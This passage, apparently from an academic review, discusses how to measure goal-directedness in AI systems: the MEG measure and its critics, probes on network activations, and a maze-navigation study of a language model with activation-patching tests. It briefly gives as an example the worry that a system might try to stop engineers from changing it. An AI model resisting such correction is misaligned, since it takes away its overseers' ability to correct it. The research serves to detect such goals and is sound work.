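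We can answer any one of these questions by experiment. If we swap the cheddar for brie and the mouse still comes, it wasn't after cheddar in particular. MEG can detect such differences, as it did when the narrower goal predicted the agent's path on the grid better than the official one. But two goals that lead to the same choices in every situation we have tested get the same score, and we can never test every situation. Behavioural definitions face the same difficulty with Scheffler's cat, which would have gone for cream as readily as a mouse. A measure can therefore rule out many goals, but it can't narrow them down to exactly one. Ruling out many is usually enough for practical purposes. For example, someone who worries that a system is trying to stop engineers from changing it doesn't need to know exactly which engineers it objects to.

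Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG is designed for one agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. They imagine two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. A mouse that sees the other turn away has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. When each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially.

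The loop arises partly because we draw the choices as simultaneous. A real mouse can respond only to what the other has already done, so the loop disappears if we draw each moment separately. We could then score one mouse and treat the other as part of its surroundings. But the score would hold only while the other mouse kept the same habits, and the calculation might still be far too long. These problems limit what anyone can measure, but they aren't a reason to doubt that the mice want the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

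Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim seems right about MEG, and MacDermott and colleagues say something close to it. The first doesn't follow. We choose which outcomes to consider and which situations to observe, but once we have chosen, we can't make a wandering mouse score 0.69. Similarly, the number of bits we save in describing Dennett's dots depends on the code, but no code can save bits by describing stripes that aren't there. Rajcic and Søgaard have a better case when several goals predict behaviour equally well, since we then can't tell from the score which of them is *the* goal.

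They propose studying systems in realistic simulations with many agents, where researchers could observe features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without first positing inner goals. This fits well with Hill and colleagues' warning, which they cite, against merging a description with its explanation. But they also say Hill and colleagues hold that normative patterns of action, not goals, *cause* goal-directed behaviour, a question Hill and colleagues leave open.

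### Looking for goals inside a network

Even someone who defines goal-directedness by behaviour may need to look inside a system to detect it. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, an online essay, favours a behavioural definition, as Nagel did, but on the grounds that we care about a range of possible behaviours, not because behaviour is all we can observe. It argues that knowing a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what the system would do.

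Researchers usually look inside a neural network with a probe, a smaller program that they train to read information from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it works). Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from explanatory fit, asking roughly how much more likely a system's behaviour would be if someone had chosen a reward and found a good way to earn it than if someone had chosen the behaviour at random. They also compare rewards spread widely with rewards that come in only a few places. The latter should favour systems that look further ahead.

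To apply this comparison to language models, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens in each text. A probe trained on activations from some of these copies could also tell how much feedback copies trained on a different set of problems had received, and it placed the ten-token copies between the other two kinds. This is good evidence that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace, but weak evidence about goals, because predicting one random token doesn't require a model to look further ahead than predicting all of them. The probe detects an effect of training that is among the causes of the model's behaviour, but nobody has shown that this effect is a goal.

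Rajcic and Søgaard tested a different probe on up to 1,000 small networks that they had trained, each on one of two sorting tasks. The probe was used to identify each network's task from its weights, the fixed numbers that determine what the network does, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same thing in many different ways.

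This result is a useful warning that a probe trained on one system may not work on another. But a network's weights determine how it sorts every point, so if the two tasks required different sorting, the difference must have been somewhere in the weights. The probe didn't detect it, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of probe they used may be why. It is also doubtful whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all.

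### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, find its way one step at a time through mazes written out as text, to a square marked as the goal. The model could see the whole maze. It made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls.

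The model chose worse moves as the mazes became larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success didn't seem to depend on accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. But it also picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts when there was no door, and in mazes with two equally short routes it picked up a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. It may be responding to a usually good marker in the wrong situation, to use Hill and colleagues' description of toads.

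Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The better kind of probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time and produced a rough map. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, even in the largest mazes, but it was much worse at finding walls.

They used these maps to test whether some of the model's mistakes were reasonable given what it "believed". On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were among the best available on the map read from its activations. Of its mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent would have been correct moves on that map. They also used a separate probe to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, but it rarely got more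 than the first few moves right.

So the two kinds of evidence broadly agree, though less closely than these figures suggest. The model's moves fitted the real maze better than they fitted the decoded map (86.9 per cent on average, by the figures for each maze size). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but some improvement was to be expected because a move then had more chances to count as correct. The figure of 57.9 per cent also needs to be compared with chance. In an open maze, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a move that was wrong in the real maze could easily be right on an inaccurate map, even if that map played no part in the model's choice.

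Agreement between the decoded map and the model's moves also wouldn't show that the map guides the moves, since both depend on the maze in the instructions. To test for a causal link, Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary experiments in which they replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a maze where the goal or the starting point was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it answers. The first is much like showing the model a different maze, and the second is much like giving it a different answer, so neither shows that the decoded map guides the moves. Arghal and colleagues say that the causal link remains to be established.

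In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues established such a link in a simpler case. They trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board in its activations, and altered that representation. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also recommends intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal.

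Even a successful intervention on the map might not show that the model has a goal. In these mazes, "goal" is the name of a square, and a model could represent where that square is without aiming to reach it. Arghal and colleagues could give the model the same mazes and instruct it to stay as far from that square as possible. If the decoded map stayed the same but the model now moved away from the square, the map would be evidence of something like a belief, and researchers would have to look elsewhere in the network for anything like a desire.
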